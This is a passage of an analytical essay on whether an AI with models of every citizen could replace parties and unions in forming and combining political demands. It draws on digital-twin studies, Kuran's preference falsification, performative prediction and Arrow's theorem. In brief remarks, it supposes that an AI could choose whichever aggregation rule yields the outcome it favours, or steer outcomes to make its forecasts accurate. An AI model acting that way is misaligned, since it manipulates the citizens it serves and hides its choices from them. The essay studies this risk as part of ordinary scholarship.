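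The researchers also tested a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing volunteers always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. For example, when left-wing volunteers chose between one of Lula's proposals and one from outside his programme, every model predicted their choice correctly at least 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the rule.

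This is some evidence for premise 3, since the models could describe a party's supporters better than its programme did. But a programme is an offer to the whole electorate, not an estimate of what each supporter thinks, so it is fairly easy to beat. A party that polled its members might do much better. The main test also gave the models no way to distinguish two volunteers with the same demographic description. And the models, which are now old, sometimes changed their answer when the researchers reversed the order of two proposals.

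In newer work in the thesis, Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues model Swiss parties. They built AI agents for many individual lawmakers from two decades of speeches, votes and documents, then had agents from the same party deliberate about twelve proposals that went to popular votes between 2024 and 2026. The resulting statements often covered more of the range of views within a party than its official communications did, although mostly for parties of the left and centre. An AI might therefore summarize a party's internal disagreements better than its press office, which has reason to play them down. But the agents depended on the lawmakers' public record, much of which exists because parties put them in parliament.

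Ordinary citizens leave no such record, so their agents have to ask them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps a written memory of her views and uses it to write opinions on new subjects, often without consulting her. When the paper was written, the site's 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations.

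Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were, rather than asking users to grade them for accuracy. They reasoned that people who really differ should have agents that differ. Opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.745, against 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the subject. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. The interview comparison is limited because only 33 opinions followed an interview, and people willing to be interviewed may have more unusual views. Still, the pattern resembles the pull towards typical answers in the survey studies.

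Users could correct what their agents wrote, but only eight of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site ever revised one. Some of the other 83 may have read their agents' opinions and agreed with them, but many probably never looked.

### Similar accuracy, opposite majorities

An AI that gets many individuals wrong can still get the total right if its mistakes cancel out. Suppose 520 of 1,000 people favour a new tram line and 480 oppose it, so true support is 52%. The table shows the level of support two AIs would report if each were right about roughly 85% of these people.

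| Errors | Supporters identified | Opponents mistaken for supporters | Predicted support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 15% of each side | 442 | 72 | 51.4% |
| Misses 20% of supporters and 10% of opponents | 416 | 48 | 46.4% |

Suppose 520 people support a new tram and 480 oppose it, and an AI predicts each person's view. If it misclassifies 15% of each side, it counts 78 supporters as opponents and 72 opponents as supporters. These errors nearly cancel, so it correctly reports a majority for the tram. If it misclassifies 20% of supporters and 10% of opponents, it counts 104 supporters as opponents but only 48 opponents as supporters, so it wrongly reports a majority against. Its accuracy is 85% in the first case and 84.8% in the second, and those figures alone would give no reason to expect different results.

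If true support is *s*, and the AI mistakes a share *a* of supporters for opponents and a share *b* of opponents for supporters, predicted support is *s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*b*. When *a* and *b* are equal, the AI predicts the right majority as long as both are below one half. With *b* at 10% and true support at 52%, it predicts the wrong majority once *a* rises above about 13%. So in a close vote, a difference of a few points between the two error rates can reverse the predicted outcome.

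Such differences are common. All six models in the Brazilian study predicted liberals better than conservatives, and Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. If the people who need the tram are poorer than those who don't, the AI may well undercount them. Richer data can narrow these gaps too. In the study by Park and colleagues, the gap in accuracy between ideological groups shrank from 7.9 points with demographics to 5.2 points with interviews and surveys. The groups also differed by 5.2 points in how consistent people's own answers were.

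An AI could also correct its total by checking its models against a random sample of people. If the sample showed that it misclassified 20% of supporters and 10% of opponents, it could reverse the formula by subtracting 0.10 from its predicted 0.464 and dividing the result by 0.70 to recover 0.52. But the sample would have to be large, since an ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points and can't reliably tell 52% from 50%. The AI would also need a new sample for each question on which its errors might differ, so it would be relying mostly on surveys to find the total.

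Models are more useful when the survey is very small. In the Brazilian study, the choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained only about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were with all 267. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised the figure to about 75%.

### People who hide what they want

All the survey tests treat a person's recorded answer as the truth. If she lied, a twin that repeats the lie gets full marks.

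The economist Timur Kuran studied this problem in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He called it preference falsification when people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. In his account, each person has a private preference and a public one that they express to others. Each person also has a threshold, which is how much open opposition they need to see before they will join it.

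Kuran showed in an earlier article, *Now Out of Never* (1991), how much can depend on one person's threshold for joining a protest. In his example of a ten-person society, one person will protest alone, and two more will join once they see two people protesting. The others need to see three, four, five, six, seven, eight and ten. Nobody joins the first protester, and the regime looks secure. But if one of the two people waiting for two protesters becomes slightly braver and needs to see only one, she joins. That brings in a third person, who brings in a fourth, until nine of the ten are protesting. Almost nothing about people's private opinions has changed. An AI that had modelled all ten from their public behaviour the day before would have classed nine of them as content.

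Kuran used this model to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone. He cited a survey from a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which about three quarters of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise. Those who had hidden their discontent could not know how many of their neighbours were doing the same.

People also misreport what they want for reasons other than fear. Suppose two neighbourhoods want the same library, and an AI will build it wherever residents want it more. Residents of both then have a reason to exaggerate how much they want it. A worker likewise has good reason not to tell her employer the lowest wage she would accept. An AI could check some of these claims against behaviour, for instance by looking at how often residents borrow books. But residents who found out could borrow more books just to support their claim.

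Autocratic governments have long ruled people who conceal their views. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), Ronald Wintrobe called the resulting problem the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn from their declarations of support, because his opponents also have reason to declare support.

Researchers sometimes get around this with a list experiment. They show one random group three harmless statements and another group the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". Each person says only how many of the statements they agree with. If the average is 2.0 for the short list and 2.6 for the long one, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement. In an online survey in China, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) found that support for the regime was around 25 percentage points lower by this method than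 when they asked directly. But in similar experiments in Russia in early 2015, Timothy Frye and colleagues put support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, within ten points of the figure from direct questions, which suggests that fear was not hiding a discontented majority there.

List experiments encourage honesty because researchers can't tell which statements a particular person agreed with. This is a problem for premise 3, because the method that makes people more truthful also prevents anyone from using their answers to model them individually.

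Officials also withhold information from rulers. In *Concealing Corruption* (2018), Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen compared complaints that Chinese citizens had posted online with internal reports to senior officials. The reports systematically omitted corruption complaints that implicated lower-level officials or their associates. An AI that read the original complaints would see the omitted ones and would have no career reason to hide them. But it would still miss complaints that citizens were afraid to write. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts argue that censorship and self-censorship also leave autocracies with poorer data for training AI.

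### What greater intelligence could fix

A superintelligence would probably remove many of the weaknesses in today's digital twins. Their tendency to give typical answers does not look permanent, since richer data and better training have already reduced it. A superintelligence could also interview everyone, notice which groups it understood badly and spend more time with them. Its accuracy could even exceed the consistency of people's own answers, which researchers often treat as an upper limit. Suppose a man would answer yes to a question nine times out of ten, depending on his mood. Two separate answers from him would agree 82% of the time, but an AI that always predicted yes would be right 90% of the time. The remaining errors might be impossible to remove, because people may not have a settled preference on some questions.

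Concealment is harder to overcome by intelligence alone. Suppose two employees applaud the director's speech, one because she agrees with it and the other because she is afraid. If they have behaved alike whenever the AI has observed them, it cannot work out which is which by reasoning. It needs evidence from a situation in which they would act differently, such as a conversation at home. An AI with access to enough private conversations might get that evidence, but people who knew it was listening would be more careful at home too, so wider surveillance could make the evidence worse. A superintelligence could avoid this problem only if private opinions leave traces that people cannot control, perhaps in their pulse or brain activity. Nobody knows how much such traces would reveal about a person's view of a pension reform.

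The AI could instead try to make it safe for people to answer honestly. An AI that served the public would have good reason to do this, but it would need to convince people that their answers would never be used against them, which might require outside audits. This would be much harder for an AI that served a ruler or an employer, because they might well want to identify their critics.

When people are afraid to say what they want, a union they trust may know more about their demands than a far more intelligent AI they don't trust. In *What Do Unions Do?* (1984), the economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff argued that workers are unlikely to tell an employer what they think if it can dismiss them for it, whereas a union can speak for them collectively. A union official can report that the night shift is dangerously understaffed without saying who complained. An AI's model of an individual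 links each complaint to that person. A superintelligence could protect workers by collecting only anonymous complaints, but it would then lack the individual models on which the argument that it doesn't need organizations depends.

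## Whether demands exist before people organize

The argument for direct modelling depends on people already having demands, which an AI could identify if it understood each person well enough. Some demands are like this. A tenant with a cold flat wants heating whether or not she has met her neighbours. But suppose the landlord offers to replace the boiler if all forty households accept a higher rent. Some tenants won't know whether they want this until they hear what the others can afford, and what they are prepared to demand may depend on who will support them. An AI that modelled each tenant before they met might find only half-formed opinions.

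Preference formation is the process by which people come to want things, often through contact with others. If much of this process happens through organizations, an AI that replaced them could prevent some of the demands it was meant to aggregate from forming.

### Publics and the problems that create them

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argue that people form their political preferences in families and social groups, seldom through introspection, and usually enter politics because they have attached themselves to a group or a cause. They object that research on AI and democracy concentrates on choosing citizens by lot and getting them to deliberate, as if a group were only a temporary device for combining opinions.

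How long the groups last matters to this argument. Members who expect to deal with one another again have much more reason to compromise than strangers who meet for a weekend, because whoever gives way this year may need a favour next year.

Farrell and Han take their idea of a public from the American philosopher John Dewey's *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). People's actions affect others, and Dewey considered all the people affected by a problem a potential public. They become an actual public when they recognize the problem and act together to deal with it. Suppose a tannery pollutes a river and households downstream fall ill. At first each household may want only a better doctor. Once they talk to each other and find the cause, they can make a demand that none of them had before, for a limit on what the tannery discharges.

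A superintelligence might trace the illness to the tannery long before the households did, and infer that they would want a limit if they knew. But that inferred wish would be closer to what Yudkowsky calls their volition than to a demand. The inference would also leave open how strict a limit they would want if half of them worked at the tannery.

Groups don't necessarily improve what people want, and they can produce terrible demands. Farrell and Han, whose argument is about where demands come from, point out that civic associations in the Weimar Republic helped the Nazis rise. They also admit to overstating how much their argument differs from research on deliberation.

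### Ten years of argument over kidneys

Their first case is a dispute over the algorithm that matches kidneys from deceased donors with American patients. The scholar David Robinson wrote a book about the dispute, *Voices in the Code* (2022), and summarized it in a panel discussion that Hendrix (2023) published under the same title. About 100,000 people were waiting for a kidney, far more than could get one.

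In February 2007, hundreds of surgeons, nurses, data scientists, transplant recipients and living donors met in Dallas to discuss a proposal called "life years from transplant". Under it, the algorithm for allocating kidneys would try to maximize the years of life gained from the available kidneys. A transplant usually adds more years, compared with dialysis, for younger patients, so they would receive many more of the kidneys. Independent analysts showed the meeting that the share going to people in their twenties would rise from 7% to 23%, while the share going to people in their fifties would fall by roughly half.

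Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, spoke at lunch. He ran marathons and had looked after himself for decades, but he was now close to needing dialysis. He argued that the plan would punish him for not having needed a transplant sooner.

Objections like his helped defeat the proposal. A second plan kept each age group's chances about the same but gave the youngest and healthiest kidneys to the youngest and healthiest patients. It raised problems under age-discrimination law. The third plan, which Robinson calls a messy compromise, increased the total benefit without greatly changing older patients' chances. The new rules, introduced in 2014, also counted a patient's waiting time from the day she needed dialysis instead of the day her doctor put her on the list. The old method had favoured patients with good access to doctors, and those patients were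 more often white. After the change, transplant rates for different racial groups moved closer together.

Robinson first thought of public input as a raw material that officials could collect. He came to believe that "participation creates opinions", because participants gradually changed one another's minds about what would be fair.

An AI with a good model of Grawe could probably have predicted his objection, but it is less clear that it could have predicted in 2004 which rule patients and surgeons would accept ten years later. But perhaps most participants wanted both fairness and longer lives from the beginning and spent the decade looking for a rule that offered enough of each. If so, an AI might have searched through the possible rules in an afternoon. Robinson drew on interviews and unpublished archives, according to his publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation. These are good evidence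 that people changed their positions, but they can't establish what those people would have said if they had seen the final rule on the first day.

Robinson also found that the debates scarcely mentioned the arbitrary geographic zones that could make a patient's chances of a transplant several times higher in one state than in another. An AI might have raised this sooner. The people responsible for the transplant system held the discussions, so the case supports bringing people together more than it supports parties or unions in particular.

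### A coalition divided over abortion

Farrell and Han's second case is ISAIAH, a long-standing multi-faith organizing group in Minnesota. It helped win the "Minnesota Miracle", a set of laws passed in 2023 that gave the state one of the strongest social safety nets in the country. The laws' supporters had a majority of one in the state Senate. ISAIAH's members included churches, Black barbershops, students, white working-class people in rural areas, 500 child-care centres, and a Muslim coalition of 46 Islamic centres and community organizations.

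In 2022 the Supreme Court's Dobbs decision ended the constitutional right to abortion. ISAIAH's progressive Christians were furious, but the Muslim coalition, the barbershops and parts of the rural membership supported the decision. Doran Schrantz, then ISAIAH's executive director, recalled that suburban white women felt the coalition was now keeping them from acting on an interest of their own.

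By then the groups had been negotiating with one another for years. Their organizers met for four hours every other Monday, and leaders from each group met for three hours a month to work through disagreements and ask what a proposal would mean for each community. After difficult discussions about Dobbs, they restated their shared goals and agreed on where each group would express its own interests. The coalition held together, and the laws passed the following year.

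An AI that modelled the members individually in 2022 would have correctly found that they disagreed about abortion. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone changed her mind, but the meetings seem to have changed what members would tolerate from one another for the sake of a common programme. An AI that modelled only their policy opinions might have missed this and predicted a split. A superintelligence that also modelled their relationships might have predicted that they would stay together, but those relationships existed only because the members had been meeting for years.

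The evidence is thin and comes largely from Han's own interview with Schrantz, who had run the organization and had reason to think well of its methods. Farrell and Han also say that most such groups in American politics today don't work like ISAIAH. One success shows that an organization can create a joint demand among people who disagree, but not how often this happens.

### How a question shapes its answer

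Even someone who belongs to no group may have no opinion on an issue until asked, and the answer can depend on how the question is asked. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) reviews ways of finding out what a population wants. An ordinary poll records quick reactions to options the pollster chose. A deliberative poll, introduced by the political scientist James Fishkin, surveys people before and after they learn about an issue and discuss it in small groups, which gives them a chance to change their minds. Public and secret votes can also produce different results, because secrecy protects people from bullying while a public vote makes them answer to their neighbours.

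Revel and Pénigaud ask which of the two votes would express the real will of the people, and they don't think the question has a definite answer. They think a method can produce a reasonable picture of what people want, which a society can use as a guide, but no procedure can measure the people's will conclusively.

People's demands can depend on the setting in which they are asked, and more accurate models wouldn't solve this problem. The tests of digital twins compare a prediction with an answer that someone gave in one setting. Suppose a man would vote against a homeless shelter in a secret ballot but support it after an evening with the people who would live there. An AI might predict both answers perfectly and understand him better than any party does, but someone would still have to decide which answer to act on.

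Some wishes also stay unspoken because people have no way to express them through the available choices. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) gives the example of schools. When political pressure focuses attention on standardized test scores, parents and voters argue about how to raise them, and a shared wish for creative or well-rounded citizens may never become a demand. An AI that learned from parents' choices would conclude that they wanted higher scores.

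The same paper argues that a list of preferences records what people choose but not why. Two mothers might both pick the school with the best results, one because she believes the scores reflect good teaching and the other because she has nothing else to go by. If a parents' group persuaded the school to publish its pupils' art and music, only the second mother might change her mind. An AI would have to model people's reasons as well as their choices to predict what they would want after talking to one another.

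### Three obstacles to predicting the response

Perhaps the AI could model all of this, including how people would respond to one another and to the AI itself. In the section "Prediction Is Not Participation" of *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that this plan would lack legitimacy even if the predictions were right, and they give three reasons to expect the predictions to be wrong.

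The first difficulty is that machine-learning systems find patterns in past data, and nobody has data on how a society behaves when a very capable AI operates throughout it and everyone knows this. If an AI offered to take demands directly from individuals, some people might welcome it, while others might form new associations to bargain with it. The history of trade unions gives only a rough idea of what those associations would be like.

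The second obstacle, called reflexivity, is that people who know someone is predicting their behaviour can change it in response. Suppose residents learn that an AI closes the clinics whose patients it expects to complain least. Even those who would otherwise have said nothing then have a good reason to complain early and loudly.

The third problem is combinatorial explosion. If 30 people at a meeting can each vote yes or no, there are more than a billion possible combinations of votes. With 300 people, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. People also have beliefs about one another's beliefs, which adds still more possibilities. Modellers usually simplify by treating everyone except the person being modelled as fixed, but their predictions then fail when those other people adapt.

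These obstacles are more serious for today's systems than they would be for some possible superintelligences. Trivedi and colleagues define a "solipsistic" superintelligence as an extremely capable AI that its developers built as if the world would not react to it. In the limiting case, it can anticipate everything except the response to its own deployment, so its inability to predict that response is part of the definition. A superintelligence trained among people who adapted to it might do better. It could begin in one town, watch what happened and revise its expectations. It might also avoid the combinatorial problem by predicting totals, much as weather forecasters predict rain without following every molecule of air. This would work less well where the outcome depended on a single person, as in Kuran's example of a society in which one slightly braver citizen sets off a revolution.

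Reflexivity looks harder to overcome, because people have more reason to respond to an AI's predictions when those predictions affect them more. Trivedi and colleagues expect reflexivity to get worse as AI becomes more capable.

### A forecast that changes demand

Computer scientists call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give the example of a bank that expects a customer to default and so charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes an epidemic forecast that leads to drastic public health measures and then looks mistaken because the measures worked.

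Researchers usually test a predictive model on data that the model does not affect. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the data depend on the model, so changing the model also changes the data used to judge it. They write *D*(θ) for the distribution of outcomes that follows when someone uses a model with settings θ to make decisions.

Publishing a forecast of a public demand can change how many people make that demand. Suppose an AI wants to know how many residents of a town will sign a petition for a night bus. If it publishes nothing, 30% sign. Many others would like the bus but assume the petition is hopeless, and a high forecast would encourage them to sign. If the AI publishes a forecast that a share *p* of residents will sign, the share who actually sign is 0.2 + 0.6*p*.

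| Published forecast | Share who sign |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| 30% | 38% |
| 38% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 62% |

The forecast of 30% is correct only if the AI keeps it secret. Publishing it encourages some people who had given up, and 38% sign. If the AI then publishes 38% for a second petition, about 43% sign. Further corrections bring the forecast closer to 50%, the only forecast that comes true when published. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model when small changes to the model have small enough effects on the data and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise, retraining may never settle on a stable model.

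It is hard to say whether the demand for the bus is really 30% or 50%. The additional signers wanted the bus all along, and signed once they learned that enough of their neighbours wanted it to make signing worthwhile. A residents' association knocking on doors might have had the same effect. In this example, the AI has partly done the association's job by turning private wishes into a demand.

Keeping the forecast secret would avoid this effect but might cause others. In the earlier example, the interest rate changes the customer's chances of default even if the bank never tells her what it predicted. Similarly, if the AI quietly decides against the night bus, some residents may buy cars, and fewer people will want a bus next year.

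### Knowledge that arises through interaction

Economists had a similar argument about whether planners could replace markets. In the 1930s the economist Oskar Lange proposed that a socialist planning board could set prices by trial and error, raising them for goods that ran short and lowering them for goods that piled up. Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much of the knowledge an economy needs is local and quickly out of date, such as which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. He argued that no board could gather it all in time, but that prices let people act on what they know without reporting it to anyone.

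Lange returned to the subject in *The Computer and the Market* (1967). He wrote that he could now answer Hayek more simply, because a computer could solve the equations for supply and demand in less than a second. He considered the market a computing device that predated electronics. He accepted that some economic problems might be too complex for any computer, in which case planners would still need markets.

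This is a good reply to Hayek's point about the ship, since an AI connected to every port could find the empty space and fill it. But Hayek also made a stronger claim, most clearly in the lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (1968), that competition brings out facts nobody would otherwise know. Suppose a cook opens a stall outside a hospital and discovers that nurses coming off the night shift will pay well for soup at five in the morning, something the nurses themselves had never considered. Lange's computer would need data on how much soup they would buy at each price, which nobody could have supplied before the stall opened. A superintelligence might make a better guess than the cook, but someone would still have to sell soup to find out whether the guess was right.

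Political demands can emerge in the same way. If an employer threatens the pension scheme during pay talks, union members might discover that they would give up this year's raise to save it, a choice they might never have faced otherwise.

Hayek's argument favours letting people try things and see what happens, but it doesn't justify every organization that claims to speak for them. He severely criticized the power of trade unions. A business that misjudges its customers loses money quickly, whereas a party can misjudge its voters for years between elections. So a party that has offered much the same programme for thirty years may be discovering very little about what people want.

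### Simulating the discussion

A defender of direct modelling could accept that people form demands together and propose that the AI simulate them doing so. The AI could simulate the tenants' meeting, for example, and act on the result. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition already assumes something like this, and Gudiño-Rosero's simulated Swiss lawmakers are a modest early attempt at it.

This works best when a discussion would reach the same result whatever course it took. The sociologist Michael Macy and colleagues found reason to doubt that discussions do this in *Opinion Cascades and the Unpredictability of Partisan Polarization* (2019). They randomly divided Democrats and Republicans into separate "worlds" and asked them about unfamiliar political issues. In some worlds, participants could see which party's supporters had so far been more favourable. Often, Democrats favoured a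 proposal in one world and Republicans favoured it in another, apparently because of how the first few people happened to answer.

Suppose the AI simulates a tenants' meeting a thousand times, and the tenants demand repairs in 600 runs and a rent cut in the other 400. The AI has learned that repairs are somewhat more likely. But if it treats repairs as the tenants' demand, it has made a choice that the meeting would have made. Greater intelligence might not help. If the result depends on who happens to speak first, and no meeting takes place, there may be no fact for the AI to discover about who would have spoken first.

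When nearly every simulated meeting ends the same way, the AI can confidently predict the tenants' demand without a real meeting, but the tenants still haven't asked for anything. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* argues that such a shortcut leaves out part of the purpose of politics. The essay distinguishes aggregating citizens' preferences from forming citizens, who learn to govern by sharing responsibility for decisions and living with the consequences. Tenants don't get that experience from a simulated meeting. In ancient Athens, the Assembly met about forty times a year, and most male citizens served for a year on the council that prepared its business. Officials could have decided more quickly, but citizens would have had less practice in governing themselves.

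However, this doesn't show that a simulation would get people's demands wrong. An AI that wanted to know what people would ask for could ignore the objection unless it also wanted them to become capable citizens. Practice in self-government doesn't guarantee good decisions. The essay acknowledges that the Athenian Assembly once voted to slaughter the population of Mytilene, and that only about a tenth of the people living under Athenian rule were full citizens.

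### Forecasting its own effects

The AI might instead account for its own influence when it makes a forecast. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible because people would react to them. But in 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast could influence people and still come true.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that an algorithm can efficiently find such forecasts. They are calibrated, so events given a 70% chance, for example, happen about 70% of the time. The result holds even if people react abruptly, and the forecaster doesn't need to know in advance how they will react. But the forecaster has to make forecasts and observe what follows, and halving its error takes roughly four times as many observations. The method is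 therefore much better suited to forecasting weekly bus use than to forecasting a single vote on a new constitution.

Accurate forecasting is therefore possible despite reflexivity, but a calibrated forecast can still be a bad one. In a town of extremely suggestible residents who do whatever the forecast implies, half would sign a petition if the AI gave each of them a 50% chance of signing. All would sign if it gave each a 100% chance, and none would if it gave each a 0% chance. All three forecasts are calibrated. The first doesn't distinguish the residents who will sign from those who won't, while the other two predict every resident correctly. An AI that cared only about accuracy would prefer a unanimous town, but wouldn't care whether everyone signed or nobody did.

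Real people are less obedient, but more than one forecast of what they will do may still be self-fulfilling. If residents expect a tenants' campaign to fail, few will join and it will fail, but it might succeed if they expect it to. An AI that chooses between those forecasts helps create the demand it reports, even if it does not intend to manipulate anyone. Perdomo makes the related point that forecasters can often improve their accuracy by steering the outcome.

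### Letting the AI hold the meeting

The AI could also bring real people into a discussion. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024, does this in a limited way. Participants write their opinions, a language model drafts a statement that the group is predicted to accept, and the model revises the draft after participants criticize it. Participants can change their minds, but they encounter one another's views only through the machine. Revel and Pénigaud object that combining statements can't replace a conversation in which people give one another reasons.

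Revel and Pénigaud propose AI Reflectors, in which a language model would question each person about her opinion, offer other people's arguments and experiences, and then summarize where the population agreed and disagreed. They acknowledge that people would never meet, and worry that some might rely too heavily on the AI when forming their views. If one model spoke to everyone, it might also make their opinions more alike. Trivedi and colleagues cite evidence that language models produce homogeneous text and shift people's language towards it. Union leaders and party politicians influence their members too, but different leaders lead them towards different views.

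The AI could reduce this risk by introducing people to one another and then staying out of the conversation. It could find every tenant in the city with a broken boiler, translate between those who spoke different languages and explain the housing law in plain words. Robinson observed that taking part in public decisions takes time, and that some participatory budgeting meetings in Brazil provided childcare and food. A superintelligence could probably arrange such help cheaply for thousands of meetings. The Cosmos Institute essay expresses doubts about simulation but accepts that AI could make it easier for people to start working together.

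Of the three replies, this one gives people the best chance to form a demand of their own, and the AI would not need an existing party or union to begin. The tenants would still have to associate, though, and one meeting might not be enough. To stay together if the landlord offered half of them a better deal, they would probably have to keep meeting, learn whom they could trust and choose a spokesperson, which would make them a tenants' association even if an AI had introduced them.

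## Combining demands when everyone's preferences are known

Suppose a superintelligence has a perfect model of every citizen, and the citizens have settled preferences that they aren't hiding. As the Ostrogorski paradox showed, someone still has to choose an aggregation rule, which is a procedure for turning many individual preferences into one collective choice. Combining the citizens' demands is a matter of computation, according to premise 4 of the argument for direct modelling, but only after that choice has been made.

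In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), Konya, Turan and colleagues propose that powerful systems, including AI, should follow the "will of humanity", which they define as everyone's considered preferences among all possible futures. They represent these preferences as a matrix with a row for each person. They acknowledge that turning the matrix into a single decision requires an aggregation function, but they take no firm position on which one is right.

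### Three neighbours and one grant

Ana, Ben and Carla live in the same building and have a grant that will pay for one improvement. Ana and Ben would love a gym, which Carla would never use. Solar panels would cut everyone's bills. A lift would greatly help Carla, who struggles with the stairs, but Ana lives on the first floor and would rarely use it, and Ben lives on the ground floor. The table shows how much each option is worth to each of them, assuming for now that a point means the same for everyone.

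| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Solar panels | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Lift | 1 | 0 | 30 | 31 | 0 |

If the neighbours take majority votes on two options at a time, the gym wins, because Ana and Ben prefer it to both other options. If they want the person who benefits least to benefit as much as possible, they should choose the solar panels. If they want the highest total benefit, they should choose the lift.

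Each rule has serious defenders and an obvious drawback. Majority comparison gives everyone an equal vote but doesn't count how badly Carla needs the lift. Choosing the highest total counts her need, but it can sacrifice many people's modest interests to one person's very strong one. Helping the worst-off prevents that, but it would require the neighbours to choose the solar panels even if the lift were worth 1,000 points to Carla.

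Better predictions wouldn't help here, because the numbers in the table are already correct. An AI that favoured one option could calculate all three results and adopt the rule that gave the result it wanted, since it could respectably justify any of the rules. That is a good reason to settle on a rule before anyone knows what result it will produce.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet all five of a set of conditions that each sound reasonable.

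The Marquis de Condorcet had described part of the problem in 1785. Suppose the neighbours rank their options differently:

- Ana prefers the gym, then the solar panels, then the lift.
- Ben prefers the solar panels, then the lift, then the gym.
- Carla prefers the lift, then the gym, then the solar panels.

Two of the three neighbours prefer the gym to the solar panels, two prefer the solar panels to the lift, and two prefer the lift to the gym, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The neighbours could vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, but the result would depend on which pair they voted on first. If they begin with the gym and the solar panels, the gym wins and then loses to the lift. If they begin with the solar panels and the lift, they end up with the gym, and if they begin with the lift and the gym, they end up with the solar panels.

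Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. Suppose there are more than two options and a finite number of people, each of whom ranks all the options, possibly with ties. The conditions, as they appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), are:

1. **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. **Social ordering.** It always produces a collective ranking, which may contain ties but never a cycle.
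3. **Weak Pareto.** If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
4. **Non-dictatorship.** There is nobody whose strict preferences always become the collective ones, whatever other people want.
5. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The individual rankings of any two options fix the collective ranking of those two, so changes in people's views of a third option can't affect it.

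Arrow's theorem is that no rule satisfies all five. Majority comparison, for example, meets every condition except the second.

An AI with perfect models of everyone's preferences might seem to escape Arrow's theorem, because it only has to deal with one combination of rankings. The theorem's first condition requires a rule that could handle every possible combination, and three people ranking three options can produce 2,197 of them, counting ties. Arrow imposed this condition because he imagined people choosing a rule before they knew one another's preferences. The economist Paul Samuelson insisted that the theorem doesn't limit judgments about a single known set of preferences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry agrees.

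But even if the AI avoids the theorem, it still needs a rule. It could know all three neighbours' rankings in Condorcet's example and still have no majority favourite to adopt. It would also face new preferences next year, and if it used a new method each time, citizens couldn't tell whether a decision had changed because public opinion had changed or because the method had. The economist Serge Kolm suggested that preferences people don't actually have also matter when someone has to justify a procedure. Ben may accept losing a vote more readily if he knows he would have won with one more neighbour's support.

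### How much people care

A ranking records that Carla prefers the lift to the gym but not by how much. Arrow left out the strength of preferences because he thought it made "no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. A superintelligence might be able to measure that strength, which would give it far more information than any ballot could.

The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring how much each person cares doesn't remove Arrow's impossibility if each person is measured only on their own scale. The AI also has to compare people, and which comparison it needs depends on the rule. To help the worst-off, it needs to compare how well off people would be, such as whether Carla would be worse off with the gym than Ben would be with the lift. To find the highest total, it needs to compare gains and losses, such as whether Carla would gain more from the lift than Ana and Ben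 would lose by giving up the gym. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, either kind of comparison allows rules that satisfy versions of all Arrow's conditions.

Comparing how strongly people feel would remove the impossibility, but the AI would need a common scale. Suppose it decides that stronger feelings shouldn't make anyone count for more, and scores each neighbour's favourite option 1 and least favourite 0. The gym now totals 2, the solar panels about 1.36 and the lift 1, so the gym replaces the lift as the winner although nobody's preferences have changed. An AI that understood brains perfectly might know whether Carla's relief would be more intense than Ana's enjoyment, but it would still need a reason to count intensity rather than score everyone from 0 to 1.

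Comparisons between people may be easier if they concern what people have or can do instead of what they feel. Anyone can see that Carla rarely leaves her flat. But an AI that gave her priority for that reason would be applying a view about which needs matter most, not just adding up preferences.

Even if everyone's benefits could be compared fully and without controversy, there would still be more than one possible rule for combining them. In 1978 Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved that if all such comparisons are meaningful and the rule meets several further conditions, including equal treatment of everyone, only two types of rule remain. One type ranks options by their total benefit, except perhaps when totals are tied. The other gives priority to the worst-off person, then to the second worst-off if there is a tie, and so on. This leaves far fewer rules, but the neighbours would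 still have to choose between the lift and the solar panels.

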